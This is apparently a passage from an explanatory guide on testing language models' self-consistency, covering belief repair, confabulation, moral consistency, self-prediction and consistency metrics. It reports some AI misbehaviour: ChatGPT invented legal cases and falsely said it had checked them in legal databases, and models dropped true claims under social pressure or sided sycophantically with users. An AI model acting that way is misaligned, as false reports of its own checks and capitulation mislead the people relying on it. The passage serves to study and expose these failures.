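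REFLEX made this kind of mistake with a question about which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model had correctly rejected river deltas, but it was confident in the false claims that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The solver kept both claims and reversed the correct verdict. In about 30 percent of the 50 failures that Kassner and colleagues examined, false claims survived because the model was too confident in them or the graph contained too little evidence against them.

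More questions can sometimes supply that evidence. Suppose the model also claims, with 90 percent confidence, that peahens lay their eggs in a hollow on the ground. Keeping the falsehood now means rejecting both this claim and the one about female birds, for a total penalty of 1.80. The penalty for rejecting the falsehood is still 0.97, so the program correctly rejects it. This works only if the model's other claims are mostly true. The model that mistook an octahedron for a cube would have answered further questions with facts about cubes, which would have supported its mistake.

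Adding up confidences can also give strange results. Suppose a claim held with 95 percent confidence conflicts with each of two claims held with 60 percent confidence. The penalty is 0.95 for rejecting the strong claim and 1.20 for rejecting both weak ones, so the program rejects the strong claim. If the three confidences were independent probabilities, the strong claim being true and both weak ones false would be about eight times as likely as the reverse (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, against 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018). Kassner and colleagues adjusted their model's confidence scores before using them. Anyone who tries this by hand should at least check whether several low-confidence claims have outweighed a high-confidence one.

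### Repairing an order

Repairs are easier to judge when the claims describe an order that someone can look up. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models compare pairs of items, such as which of two US states lies further east. They then tried two ways of turning each model's answers into a consistent order.

The graph-based repair draws an arrow for every comparison. A consistent set of answers has no cycles, so the program finds the cycles, ranks the items in an order that roughly follows the arrows, and reverses any arrow that goes against that order. The energy-based repair starts from a consistent order by placing every item on a line, then moves the items little by little to fit the model's answers better. If the model claims that A comes before B, the penalty is 1 plus A's position minus B's, or zero if that is negative.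 The penalty is zero when A is at 2 and B is at 5, but if their positions are swapped it is 4, and the program moves them towards each other until they eventually pass.

Both methods always produce a consistent order, but not always an accurate one. When Lin and colleagues used the graph-based repair to redraw the map of the United States, GPT-4o's version resembled the real map, with some states out of place. The small model Qwen2-7B had been so inconsistent that its repaired map looked almost random. The researchers also tested the energy-based repair by reversing some of the comparisons in the true order of the states. It recovered almost the whole order when they reversed only a few, and its errors grew roughly in proportion to the number reversed. Such repairs work when mistakes are scattered among mostly correct answers. In those cases, a person could also have found the mistakes by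 looking for answers that didn't fit the rest.

### Changing as little as possible

Philosophers and logicians studied how to repair a set of beliefs long before language models. The best-known theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) describes its core idea as *minimal change*: new information should alter a set of beliefs as little as possible. For example, if the chatbot learns that the tour runs only in summer, it has no reason to change its claim about the ticket price.

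Identifying the smallest change is harder. Rejecting any one of the three peahen claims changes one item on the list, but rejecting the claim that female birds can lay eggs would also call into question the model's claims about hens, ducks and eagles. Sokol and colleagues distinguish how certain a claim is from how central it is, meaning how much else would have to change if it were false. A weighted calculation accounts for certainty, but it accounts for centrality only if the dependent claims are also on the list.

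Their conversations with chatbots show what happens when a model ignores centrality. In one, the user got models to agree that they and the user were friends and that friends should trust each other, then insisted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some models, including a version of Gemini, gave up the claim that Madrid is the capital. Limiting the claim about trust would have been a much smaller change, since the models had only just accepted it and hardly anything else depended on it.

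AGM doesn't protect against this. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that critics object to the theory's assumption that new information must always be accepted, which would be a bad rule for a chatbot with an insistent user. They also object that it keeps no record of which beliefs a person derived from others. That record is useful in a questioning session, because a model that withdraws a claim should usually also withdraw any claims that rested only on it.

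People often don't make minimal changes either. In one experiment in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), participants received an explanation for an inconsistency, and 85.5 percent of their 413 responses were non-minimal, meaning they changed a general rule or more than two statements. Responses that changed only particular facts counted as minimal. For example, someone might accept that nobody can enter a closed museum, that the museum is closed, and that a group has just gone in. If they learn that the group had a private booking, it makes sense to change the rule, although this counts as non-minimal. The smallest change may leave the conflict unexplained, but the result doesn't show that larger changes are better.

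### What models do when support disappears

A model that withdraws one claim needs to work out which others to withdraw too. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this with a simple selection task. The rule was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scored 7, B scored 9 and C scored 5, and B had priority. The model chose B. The user then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. B was still the right choice because it had the highest score.

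Ten open-weight models averaged 100 percent accuracy on the first questions. After the withdrawal, they were right only 46.7 percent of the time when the answer should have stayed the same, compared with 93.1 percent when it should have changed. Some seem to have treated the candidate that lost priority as eliminated and compared only the other two. Letting the models write a brief reason before answering raised accuracy on the answers that should have stayed the same from 46.7 to 74.5 percent. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped much less. Across four tasks, it raised accuracy on such answers by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 for a general request to be accurate.

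*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) found the opposite problem in some small models. It made one small edit to a set of premises and asked the same question again, then measured *inertia* (keeping a previously correct answer that should now change) and *over-flipping* (changing a correct answer that should stay). Qwen3-1.7B showed inertia in 60 percent of the relevant cases and never over-flipped. It was always right when the edit added a supporting fact, but always wrong when the edit removed support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. A smaller model answered "uncertain" to everything after the edit, which avoided inertia in some cases without showing any understanding. The percentages are rough because each model was tested on only 20 or 30 cases.

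The two studies used different tasks and wording, and the explicit instruction to withdraw a statement may itself have been a hint that the answer should change. Earlier work that Sokol and colleagues review also found both kinds of error. Imran and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect improvement. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, they found that larger and more capable models adjusted their probabilities more coherently when given evidence.

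For now, when a model withdraws a claim, a questioner shouldn't assume that the model has updated its other claims correctly. They can go through each claim that depended on the withdrawn one and ask, "What else supports this, and is that enough?" The model should give its reasons before its verdict.

### Testing a reconciliation

Suppose the model proposes this repair: "The museum is closed on Mondays, except that guided tours can enter on Monday mornings in summer." This removes the contradiction, but that is easy to achieve. The questioner can test the repair in three ways.

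One test of the repair is whether it decides new cases. It implies that a visitor without a tour booking can't enter on a Monday in July, and that a tour group can't enter on a Monday in December. "The museum is generally closed on Mondays, though exceptions may apply" decides neither case, so it removes the contradiction only by claiming less. The questioner should write down the implied answers before asking the model about these cases. If the model's answers differ from the implied ones, it hasn't applied its own repair.

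The questioner should also test the repair in a new conversation. They can paste in the revised list of claims and ask whether they can all be true together. They can also ask several times, without mentioning the repair, whether the museum admits anyone on Mondays. If the model usually answers that nobody can enter on Mondays at any time of year, it probably produced the summer exception to settle the earlier conversation.

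Finally, the repair must do more than reword the claims. Changing "closed" to "not open to the public" sounds like a concession, but the claim still conflicts with a public tour. A simple check is to look for a situation in which the old and new versions imply different things. If nobody can find one, the repair has only reworded the claims. The summer exception passes because the two versions differ about a tour group arriving on a Monday in July.

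A bad repair can pass all three tests. "Every female bird can lay eggs except the peahen" is false, but it gives answers for new cases and changes a claim, and a model that is confident in it may accept it in any context. The questioner should therefore ask what makes the peahen different and whether the same reason would apply to other birds. If the only reason for the exception is that it removes the conflict, it is probably a patch.

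### Clarification and confabulation

A model may also explain a conflict by describing what it meant or how it checked. In *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning* (2024), the philosopher Jennifer Nagel examines when these explanations usefully clarify and when they are *confabulation*, a plausible story with no connection to what produced the claim.

Nagel's main example of confabulation involves Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who used ChatGPT in 2023 to prepare a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. ChatGPT supplied court cases that didn't exist. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, it replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, though that version of ChatGPT had no access to either. She explains that once a claim is in the context, it affects which continuation is most probable, which favors inventing a backstory for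 the claim over retracting it.

Questions about the parts of a problem work better. Nagel describes a test in which the language model PaLM had to work out how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. PaLM answered 50. After seeing a similar problem solved in steps, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and got 9. On a large set of such problems, its accuracy rose from 17.9 to 58.1 percent. PaLM could already do each small sum, and writing out the steps put the results into its context, where it could use them.

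Nagel contrasts this with focusing on a single claim to confirm it. So "Are you sure about the summer exception?" is a poor question, because the easiest way to continue is to defend the exception. It is better to ask separately when the museum opens in July, who may enter on a Monday, and whether tours need a booking. It is useful to learn if the answers don't support the exception.

The same caution applies when a model separates two senses of a word. "By 'closed' I meant that the ticket desk was shut" is a claim about the past that the questioner usually can't verify. But they can check the implied claim that tour groups can enter while the desk is shut. Current models can often search the web, so a model that says it double-checked may have done so, and the record of its searches will show whether it did.

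### When to stop

There is always another question to ask, so the questioner needs a rule for stopping. One useful idea is *erotetic equilibrium* ("erotetic" means "about questions"), from *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025). A judgment is in this state if a person would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. Koralus writes about how AI could help people think for themselves, but the idea also works for a model's claims.

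The word "appropriate" is essential because, as Koralus argues, trying to consider every possible question leads to scepticism and paralysis. Scientists don't have to rule out an evil demon before they trust an experiment, and someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether there are better friends at another table. Another reason to limit the questioning of language models is that, in Song's experiments, repeated rounds of review mostly added false reports.

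Before starting, the questioner can list the questions whose answers would affect what they plan to do. They ask the model each question in neutral words. If an answer gives a good reason to change a claim, they revise the claim and repeat the questions that are relevant to it. They stop when a full round leads to no more revisions. If the claims are still changing after a preset number of rounds, they record the conflict as unresolved.

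A change to the model's claims counts only if the question gave the model a reason for it. Koralus points out that questions can manipulate people as well as inform them, and gives the example of a food delivery app that asks hungry customers whether they have seen what is popular today. Customers may then switch to a meal they wouldn't choose on reflection. A model that abandons the summer exception because the user sounds doubtful has likewise changed its answer without being given a reason.

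A claim that survives the questions may still be false. Koralus notes that a philosophy tutor and a student can consider the same questions and each reach a stable view, but still disagree. Someone deciding whether to visit the museum on a Monday in July might need to ask only whether the tour runs that day, whether it is full, and which door to use. If the model's answers remain stable, the next step is to stop questioning it and check the museum's website.

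## Questioning a model about values and about itself

On moral and political questions, a questioner can often check only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. No source can settle whether a doctor may ever reveal a patient's secret the way a museum's website can settle whether a tour runs on Mondays. When a model makes claims about itself, the questioner can also ask what it would do and compare the answer with what it does.

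### Testing a principle against cases

Suppose a model claims that doctors should never reveal what a patient tells them. The questioner asks whether the rule has exceptions, then writes a few cases in which following it could lead to people being harmed. One patient plans to attack his former wife, and another is an airline pilot hiding his epilepsy from his employer.

The questioner should present each case several times, each time in a fresh context without the rule. If the rule is visible, the model may simply apply it, which shows only that it can follow a written instruction. If the model usually answers that the doctor should warn the former wife, its verdict contradicts the rule. It can then add an exception to the rule or give up the verdict, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes with the phrase "bite the bullet". The pilot case tests the exception. If the model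 allows doctors to speak out when other people are in serious danger, but would keep the pilot's secret, it needs to explain the difference.

On political questions, the questioner can describe the same act twice and change only who is involved. A model that defends a protest outside one politician's house should defend the same protest outside an opponent's.

Researchers have automated several such tests. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) compares seven moral principles using one-sentence scenarios that each violate one of them. If a model ranks fairness above loyalty and loyalty above sanctity, it should rank fairness above sanctity. Seven principles give 35 sets of three to check. The ranking depends on the scenarios, since a small betrayal may matter less than a gross injustice. A circular ranking is therefore good evidence of inconsistency only if the same scenarios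 appear in all three comparisons.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three fairly small open-weight models for contradictions within one school of ethics at a time, such as utilitarianism. They asked three differently framed questions about each scenario, translated the replies into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78 percent, depending on the school and the scenario. The questions brought out slightly different moral considerations, so some of the differences between replies may have been reasonable.

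A test's design can make a model look worse than it is. RIET Lab scored twelve frontier models on deriving a verdict from a moral principle, and follow-up experiments suggested that the required output format and the framing of the task accounted for a large share of the low scores.

### Adjusting advice through criticism

Deciding whether advice is unethical often takes an expert. *Oops, Did I Just Say That?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces that judgment with a process that software can check, called suggest-critic-reflect. The model suggests what to do in a realistic moral scenario, a critique follows, and the model reconsiders its advice in light of the critique. As in reflective equilibrium, either the verdict or the considerations behind it can be revised to fit the other.

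Across seven models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the method flagged 109,824 suggestions as unethical. That total depends on how many scenarios the researchers ran, so it doesn't show how often the models gave unethical advice. Ma and colleagues also used the method to repair a model's advice while the model was generating it, without access to the model's weights. It produced valid repairs for many of the flagged suggestions from ChatGPT and Llama-13B.

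A person can follow the same steps by hand. Suppose a user's colleague has confided that she is looking for another job, and the model advises the user to tell their boss. The questioner asks for the best objection to this advice, then asks what the model would now advise. If the model switches to keeping the secret, the objection may have reminded it of something it had overlooked, or the model may have given way to criticism, as models often do. The questioner can run the equivalent of a control challenge by criticising advice that is clearly sound.

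### When a tension is a real dilemma

A model might claim that a woman ought to stay with her dying father this week and also that she ought to keep a promise to be with her daughter abroad. She can't do both, but both claims may be right. If the model withdrew one to remove the conflict, its advice would be worse, because it would no longer tell her what she would be giving up.

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, examines the hope that models can use consistency to correct errors and fill gaps in what they learned. That would require truths to form a system in which they support one another and never conflict. Whether they do is more doubtful for claims about what people ought to do. If moral truths don't form such a system, a conflict between two moral principles is much weaker evidence of a mistake than a conflict between two claims about which city is further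 north.

Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that breaking each of them is sometimes justified. They still want models to aim for consistency, and to depart from it only for recognisable reasons that the models state openly. So when a model gives different verdicts on two similar cases, the questioner should ask which difference between the cases justifies the different verdicts, then test the answer on another case. If the model says that it depends on the context, it should also be able to name the part of the context that matters.

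Some inconsistencies arise from changes that should make no difference to the answer. The Scimex press summary *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes a study of self-driving car dilemmas in which labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change a chatbot's choice. *SaGE* (2024) found that the leading models of the time answered moral questions inconsistently when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. It also found that consistency and accuracy were not directly related.

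*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) treats consistency as a necessary condition for having a value. An experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) illustrates that it isn't sufficient. The researchers trained a model on moral argument, using its own scores as the reward. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3 percent of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6 percent afterwards. But when the researchers presented personal conflicts from each side's perspective, the model's tendency to agree with whoever was telling the story fell only from 45.3 to 44.0 percent.

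Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples worked better. It then reversed 2.1 percent of its verdicts when the order of the options changed, and sided with the storyteller 26.8 percent of the time. Arbitrary examples also made the verdicts more stable, but the model still sided with the storyteller 48.8 percent of the time. Reversing the options is therefore an easy test to pass. Someone who wants advice about a quarrel learns more by starting a new conversation and telling the story as the other person would.

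### Following a position through a conversation

*The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (Ratnakar and Raghavendra, 2025) tested whether models keep their positions over many questions. Its Chameleon benchmark contains 1,180 conversations on contested topics in 12 fields, including vaccines, nutrition and data privacy. Each conversation has 15 questions written by GPT-4o. About a third of the questions ask for counter-evidence, criticise methods or pose trade-offs and hypotheticals. Three models answered using web search results, and GPT-4o labelled each answer supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

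The label can change at most 14 times in a conversation. It changed 1.9 times on average for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.4 for Llama 4 Maverick and 9.2 for GPT-4o mini. Changing how randomly the models responded made almost no difference.

These counts probably overstate how often the models changed their minds. The paper describes the labels as stances on the conversation's topic, but the instructions to GPT-4o define "supportive" as agreeing with "the premise". A model that claims throughout that moderate coffee drinking is safe for most people might be labeled "supportive" when one question presumes that coffee is harmless and "critical" when the next presumes that it damages the heart. A move from "supportive" to "balanced" also counts as a change, and a request for counter-evidence invites a balanced answer.

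The benchmark's overall score has a further problem. It combines the frequency of label changes (*S*), the model's apparent confidence when the label changes (*K*) and the share of sources it re-uses (*R*):

score = √((*S*² + *K*² + *R*²) ÷ 3)

For GPT-4o mini, *S* is 9.15 ÷ 14, or about 0.65, and *R* is about 0.80. Even if *K* were zero, the score would be at least 0.59, but the paper reports 0.51. The counts of label changes also have flaws, but they are easier to interpret than the score.

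A better way to track a model's position is to write it as a claim and, after every turn, ask the model about that claim in a copy of the conversation.

### Consistent answers without a settled belief

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of side check in a guessing game. One model received a list of ten numbers or ten things, secretly chose one, and answered yes-or-no questions from another model. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which item it had chosen. The table shows how often the choice changed from turn to turn and how many games contained answers that visibly contradicted each other. None of these models used extended reasoning.

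| Model | Choice changed, numbers | Choice changed, things | Visible contradiction, numbers | Visible contradiction, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

GPT-4o changed its choice at least once in every game without ever visibly contradicting itself. This is possible because several items can fit the same answers. If a model has said only that its animal is a bear with some white fur, it can switch from a polar bear to a panda unnoticed. The researchers had set the randomness to zero, so random picks are an unlikely explanation. More plausibly, the model had no fixed choice because it had never written one down. The choice stopped shifting when the researchers put it in the context.

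Luo and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its later choices close to its first. In the number game, this reduced the share of turns on which its choice changed from 37 to 14 percent, but every game still contained a visible contradiction in the model's answers.

The game is poor evidence that a model's moral views shift as easily as its secret number, because the number is arbitrary, while training can push a model firmly towards one view of, say, slavery. But the game does show that a model can give a series of consistent answers without having a settled belief. If later questions depend on the model's position, the questioner should have it state that position first.

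### What a model says it would do

It is easy to get a model to describe itself, but much harder to trust the description. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared twelve models' predictions of their own behaviour with how they behaved on nine tests, including tests of lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning correct answers. Each test measured how often a model did something in different situations, such as how often it gave up a correct answer in each academic subject. The researchers then asked the model to predict those rates.

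They scored the predictions by their correlation with the real rates. A score of 1 means the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 means they are no guide to which situations bring out the behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
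| The model, shown its own past results | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same results | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, shown the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking the model about itself didn't help predict its behaviour, though more information did. Its self-predictions matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

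One possible objection is that the models behaved too similarly for self-knowledge to matter. On some tests they did. But on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to about 97 percent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, and self-predictions were still weak. (Those tests involved long interactions, and the model saw only how they began, so the task was also harder.)

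Models given only a description consistently predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. "How often would a capable AI assistant do this?" is therefore a better question than "Would you do this?", although neither replaces testing the model.

Other studies have also found that models' self-descriptions are unreliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models about 23 aspects of their behaviour on everyday tasks and found that the answers only partly matched what the models did. How well self-reports match behaviour also depends on who rates the behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), self-reports on a trait related to helpfulness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from other language models, but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour.

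A self-description can also look accurate because it influences the behaviour that follows. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about their attitudes and intentions on specific tasks, then had them do the tasks either in the same conversation or in a new one. They repeated this for each model with different instructions and randomness settings, and measured whether self-reports and behaviour changed together.

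| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The link remained for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The models described their sycophancy fairly similarly in both arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one didn't predict that in the other. The questionnaire apparently influenced their behaviour when it was in the context. For implicit bias, the correlation was negative in both arrangements, so a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers.

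The honesty result is compatible with the low scores in *Strangers to Themselves* because the two studies measured different things. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model could predict which situations would bring out a behaviour, while Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a model's self-report and behaviour varied together when its settings changed.

### Does questioning reveal views or produce them?

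Researchers disagree about how much a model's answers reflect views it already had. The best argument that they do is that training shapes the weights before any conversation begins. If the weights favour one side of a question, different prompts should bring out the same preference. The honesty result fits this, since the link remained when the self-report was no longer visible. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs, which would be odd if those beliefs formed only during the debate.

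On the other hand, a model's weights may not determine its position on a question before the conversation begins. Each answer enters the context and makes later answers consistent with it more likely, so the model may settle on a consistent position that a different conversation might not have produced. The guessing game shows that this can happen, and the sycophancy result shows that a stated intention can shape later behaviour. Betz and Richardson's account of inconsistency adds another reason, since a model that has learned conflicting opinions from many authors may have no coherent view until someone gets it to resolve the conflict.

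Both sides could be partly right. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes experiments that altered the internal activity of four models. The changes that shifted a model's self-reports were almost unrelated to those that shifted its behaviour. Questioning a model could therefore reveal a stable self-description that has little to do with how the model acts.

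A questioner can test which explanation fits a particular view by checking how the model answers in a fresh context, without the earlier questioning. Suppose the model, when asked directly, said that doctors must never reveal a secret, but after an hour of questions settled on an exception for serious danger to others. The questioner can then put the case of the pilot to the model in 20 fresh contexts, without mentioning either rule. If the model has the doctor report the pilot in 18 of them, it already leaned towards the exception, and its direct answer was misleading. If it does so in only 2, the questioning probably produced the new view.

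The questioner should try several cases on which the two rules disagree, since a single case might be unusual. Repeating the whole session with the questions in a different order also helps. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, discusses the old objection that reflective equilibrium can lead to several equally coherent sets of beliefs. If two sessions with the same model reach different final positions, at least one of those positions depends partly on the course the questioning took.

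Whether that matters depends on what the questioner wants. Brophy describes reflective equilibrium as a way to build a coherent view from imperfect first judgments, so a view reached only through questioning may be better supported than the direct answer. Someone who wants advice about the pilot can judge that view by the reasons given for it, but someone deciding whether to use the model to advise a hospital's doctors needs to know what answers it will give in new conversations, when none of those questions are in its context.

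## Measuring self-consistency

A single contradiction shows that a model can contradict itself, but not how often. To compare two models, or one model before and after an update, a tester needs to measure how often each contradicts itself. The simplest measure is the *consistency rate*, the share of tests in which the model's answers agree in the way they should. If a model gives matching answers to 85 of 100 questions and their paraphrases, its consistency rate on that set of questions is 85 percent.

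### Correcting for chance

A model that guesses will also agree with itself some of the time. If it picks yes or no at random, two answers will match half the time, and if it picks among five options they will match a fifth of the time. A 70 percent rate is therefore more impressive on the second test. To put both on the same scale, testers use this correction:

corrected score = (rate − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

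For 70 percent agreement on a yes-or-no test, the score is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, so the model is 40 percent of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. With five options, 70 percent agreement gives a score of 0.63. A negative score means the model agrees with itself less often than a guesser would.

The correction also increases the uncertainty. If the 70 percent came from only 20 yes-or-no tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected score would be about 0 to 0.8.

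The formula also assumes that a model with no understanding would choose each answer equally often. A model that always answers yes will get a perfect score on any test where yes is always the consistent answer, and the correction leaves that score unchanged.

### A model judging what it has just produced

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models from five companies applied concepts the same way when producing something and when judging it. Each model first read a question from an existing test, such as a medical or finance exam, and named the concept behind it. It was then asked to produce something with a given property, such as being a valid example of the concept. Finally, in a separate prompt, the model was shown its output and asked whether the output had that property.

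The study covered 491 concepts and 3,951 individual tests of 12 kinds. These are the results for ten kinds, averaged over the models:

| What the model had to produce | Agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| An example with a list that includes a false attribute | 96% | 0.91 |
| A valid example | 94% | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 90% | 0.79 |
| An example with a list of true attributes | 89% | 0.78 |
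| Properties the concept reliably has | 89% | 0.77 |
| An invalid example | 83% | 0.67 |
| A right answer with right reasoning | 83% | 0.66 |
| A list of valid examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 79% | 0.58 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 |

In the other two kinds, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that a different option became correct, then had to solve its own version. When the new correct answer was "none of the above", Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

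A model can score low because it misjudged its output or because it failed to produce what the prompt asked for. The test of incomplete reasoning shows how hard these causes are to separate. As an example of incomplete reasoning, the researchers gave the models a question asking which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, with the answer "11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3". They considered this incomplete because it doesn't rule out division by 5. But any number between 2 and 24 that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 is prime, so the explanation is complete. If a model wrote something similar and then correctly judged it complete, the test would count the model as inconsistent.

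A model's strictness also affects its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all of its lists with a false attribute, but it also rejected 61 percent of the lists it had written to be entirely true, so it may simply tend to reject lists. A model that tends to say yes has an advantage in all ten tests in the table, because the consistent answer is always yes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated self-consistency from a tendency to say yes. One remedy, similar in purpose to a control challenge, would be to ask about each item both ways ("Is this a valid example?" and "Is this an invalid example?") and count the model as consistent only if it gets both right.

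Randomness was a smaller problem. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, on average 92 percent of a test's runs gave its most common result.

### Why the more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared self-consistency with 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI models had made in medical conversations. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and wondered if it was anxiety. The model agreed that anxiety was likely and advised seeking emergency care only if symptoms got worse. For each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated the share of related mistakes that each model repeated.

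More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. They estimate that if one model repeats 40 percent of the mistakes, a model whose corrected consistency score is 0.2 higher would repeat about 45 percent. If there were no real link, an association at least this strong would appear about 4 percent of the time.

The link between consistency and repeated mistakes exists only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not detectably the ones where it repeated more mistakes (p = 0.66). So although the analysis used 440 pairs of a model and a concept, the evidence is a comparison of about ten models, four of them from OpenAI. (The paper gives the number as ten but also reports dropping Gemini 3 Pro from this part, and nine models would account for the 440 pairs almost exactly.)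 With so few models, any other difference between the companies' models could produce the pattern.

The link also depends on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without that test, the estimated effect falls by 45 percent and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.236). The direction of the link is also odd, because a model scores well on the test by recognising that its explanation leaves something out, which ought to help it avoid omissions in medical advice. One possible explanation is that some models write thorough explanations even when told not to. These models would score badly because they would rightly judge their explanations complete, and they might also leave less out when advising patients.

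The study gives a buyer reason not to assume that the more consistent of two models is the safer one. It doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes, and a doctor can't use it to identify which of a model's answers to distrust.

### Adding a sentence that shouldn't matter

Another way to measure self-consistency is to change an irrelevant part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence on the same broad topic before each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they stated that artists can release EPs at any point in their careers. This gives no clue to the answer, so a model that knows the answer should give it with or without the added sentence.

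The researchers collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 with added sentences, then compared the two sets. They call the result Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3:

C3 = 1 − the distance between the two sets of answers

The distance runs from 0, when the two sets have the same mix of answers, to 1. In a simplified version, suppose a model gives the same title in 27 of the 30 original answers and in 18 of the 30 with an added sentence, and otherwise gives one particular wrong title. The shares differ by 0.3, so C3 would be 0.7. (The researchers used a more general distance that also works for long answers and computer code.)

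They then used AUROC to test whether C3 separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

The table compares C3 with three alternatives, with results averaged over 16 models. The first is agreement between repeated answers to the same question, the idea behind majority voting over samples. The others are agreement across paraphrases and the model's stated confidence.

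| Questions | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
| Short factual answers (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |
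| Longer factual texts (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |

Stated confidence was almost useless. C3 did best on every set, but its advantage over repeating the question was only 0.015 on the longer factual texts and 0.020 on school statistics. For some models, it did worse than repetition. On school statistics, it lowered the AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B from 0.598 to 0.549 but raised it for Mistral Medium 3 from 0.629 to 0.751. Someone who already asks each question several times may therefore gain little by adding neutral sentences, though putting a different one in front of each repetition requires no extra queries.

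The added sentences have to be neutral, because otherwise a model could reasonably change its answer. Wu and colleagues checked this on the statistics questions and found that the sentences didn't systematically raise or lower the models' accuracy, although this doesn't prove that every sentence was neutral.

Under C3's definition, a model that guessed at random could also score well, because its mix of answers would be similar with and without the extra sentence. A tester should look at how much the answers vary within each set as well. Even stable answers can be wrong. The models kept giving wrong answers to a sizeable group of the statistics questions, regardless of the added sentence.

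### Checking probabilities when nobody knows the answer

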